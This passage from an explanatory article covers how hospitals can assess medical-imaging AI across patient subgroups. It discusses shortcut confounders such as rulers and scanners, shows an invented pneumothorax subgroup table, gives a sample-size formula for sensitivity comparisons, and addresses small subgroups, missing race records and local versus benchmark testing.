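Image size can reveal which clinic took a photograph. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of a skin dataset drawn from a cancer clinic and a general clinic that use different cameras. Photographs from the cancer clinic also tend to contain rulers, which staff use to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on both sets could learn to associate a certain camera or a ruler with cancer, then fail on a patient's smartphone photograph.

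An audit like this can give developers an early warning, and it ranks demographic and technical attributes on the same scale. However, it can examine only recorded attributes, and a high score means that a model could use the attribute, not that it will. The finished model still needs to be tested.

### What a useful subgroup table contains

For each group, the table should give the numbers of patients and images, the prevalence, the AUROC, and the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold the hospital will use.

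The rows of a subgroup table should cover more than age, sex and race. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* lists the scanner, the imaging protocol, the X-ray view and the hospital's location as possible confounders. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 public models that outline brain tumours on scans from two US collections. The strongest predictors of accuracy were the tumour's type, its grade and how much of it surgeons had removed, all of which a purely demographic table would miss. Sex had a small effect and age a weak, inconsistent one. Some tumours are harder to outline, which is not evidence of unfairness, but a group with more of these tumours would get worse results. Ruffle and colleagues also released a free dashboard that produces subgroup reports without programming.

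The next table uses the invented pneumothorax model introduced earlier. In both sexes, the model detects 90% of cases with a chest drain and 60% of cases without one. Its false positive rates, also invented, are 10% with a drain and 4% without. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Patients | Images | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 0.94 | 73% (69–76) | 4.9% (4.4–5.5) |
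| Women | 2,800 | 4,000 | 9% | 0.94 | 69% (63–75) | 4.6% (3.8–5.4) |
| Men | 3,200 | 5,000 | 11% | 0.94 | 75% (71–79) | 5.2% (4.4–6.0) |
| Drain | 900 | 1,634 | 23% | 0.97 | 90% (86–94) | 10.0% (7.9–12.1) |
| No drain | 5,500 | 7,366 | 7% | 0.92 | 60% (55–65) | 4.0% (3.5–4.5) |
| Women, no drain | 2,600 | 3,528 | 7% | 0.92 | 60% (53–67) | 4.0% (3.2–4.8) |
| Men, no drain | 2,900 | 3,838 | 7% | 0.92 | 60% (53–67) | 4.0% (3.2–4.8) |

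(Some patients have images both with and without a drain, so those two rows add up to more than 6,000.)

Without the last four rows, a buyer would see a model that misses more disease in women. The last two rows show no difference between the sexes once X-rays with drains are excluded. The "no drain" row shows a sensitivity of 60%, which is the figure that matters most in an emergency department. A full table would have similar rows for age, race, X-ray view, scanner and the number of other findings, and intervals for AUROC as well.

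The intervals should come from resampling whole patients, the method Lotfinia and colleagues used. Bissoto and colleagues published cardiomegaly results in a format fairly close to this one, with rows for views, support devices and other findings, but they counted only images. They also used a dataset with more than 80 recorded factors, which few hospitals could match.

### Small groups and missing records

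Even with 6,000 patients, the six-point gap between women and men in the invented table could be due to chance. Walston and colleagues worked out how many cases a comparison needs. If *p* is the overall sensitivity and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

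This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For sensitivities of 95% and 85%, *n* is about 140. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 1,400 patients in each group. By this standard, 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software were too small to compare women and men.

A ten-point gap is large, and detecting a smaller one takes far more patients. For a five-point gap, with sensitivities of 92.5% and 87.5%, the same formula gives about 560 cases per group. Only the two largest of the 21 datasets would have had enough cases, assuming tuberculosis was equally common in both sexes.

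Subgroup performance is harder to measure in screening for a rare disease because each group contains few cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women and gives results by ethnicity, deprivation, breast density and X-ray manufacturer, which is more than most studies report. Yet 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. On Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it, but the group had only 35 cases and the confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. With 29 subgroups, one or two differences would also look significant by chance.

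Hospitals could pool their results to get larger subgroups, but they would need to use the same categories and disease definitions. Pooling can also make a difference between hospitals look like a racial gap.

Race is sometimes missing from records because patients decline to state it, and those patients may differ from the ones who answer. Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to demand more data collection and recommend a clearly labelled "unknown" row instead. Dropping these patients would hide any poor performance among them. Privacy also limits how finely a hospital can divide its results, since a row with three patients might identify them. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and almost all excluded children, so buyers should ask vendors which groups were excluded.

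Where local records are poor, Walston and colleagues suggest also testing the product on a benchmark dataset with complete demographic data, which could reveal a weakness that the hospital's own data cannot. But a good benchmark result cannot replace a local test. Yang and colleagues found that a model's gaps at one hospital often don't predict its gaps at another, and a manufacturer may have trained its product on the benchmark's public images.

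After a performance gap is published, someone still has to reduce it by changing the threshold, improving the model or choosing another product. The right choice depends on the cause of the gap.
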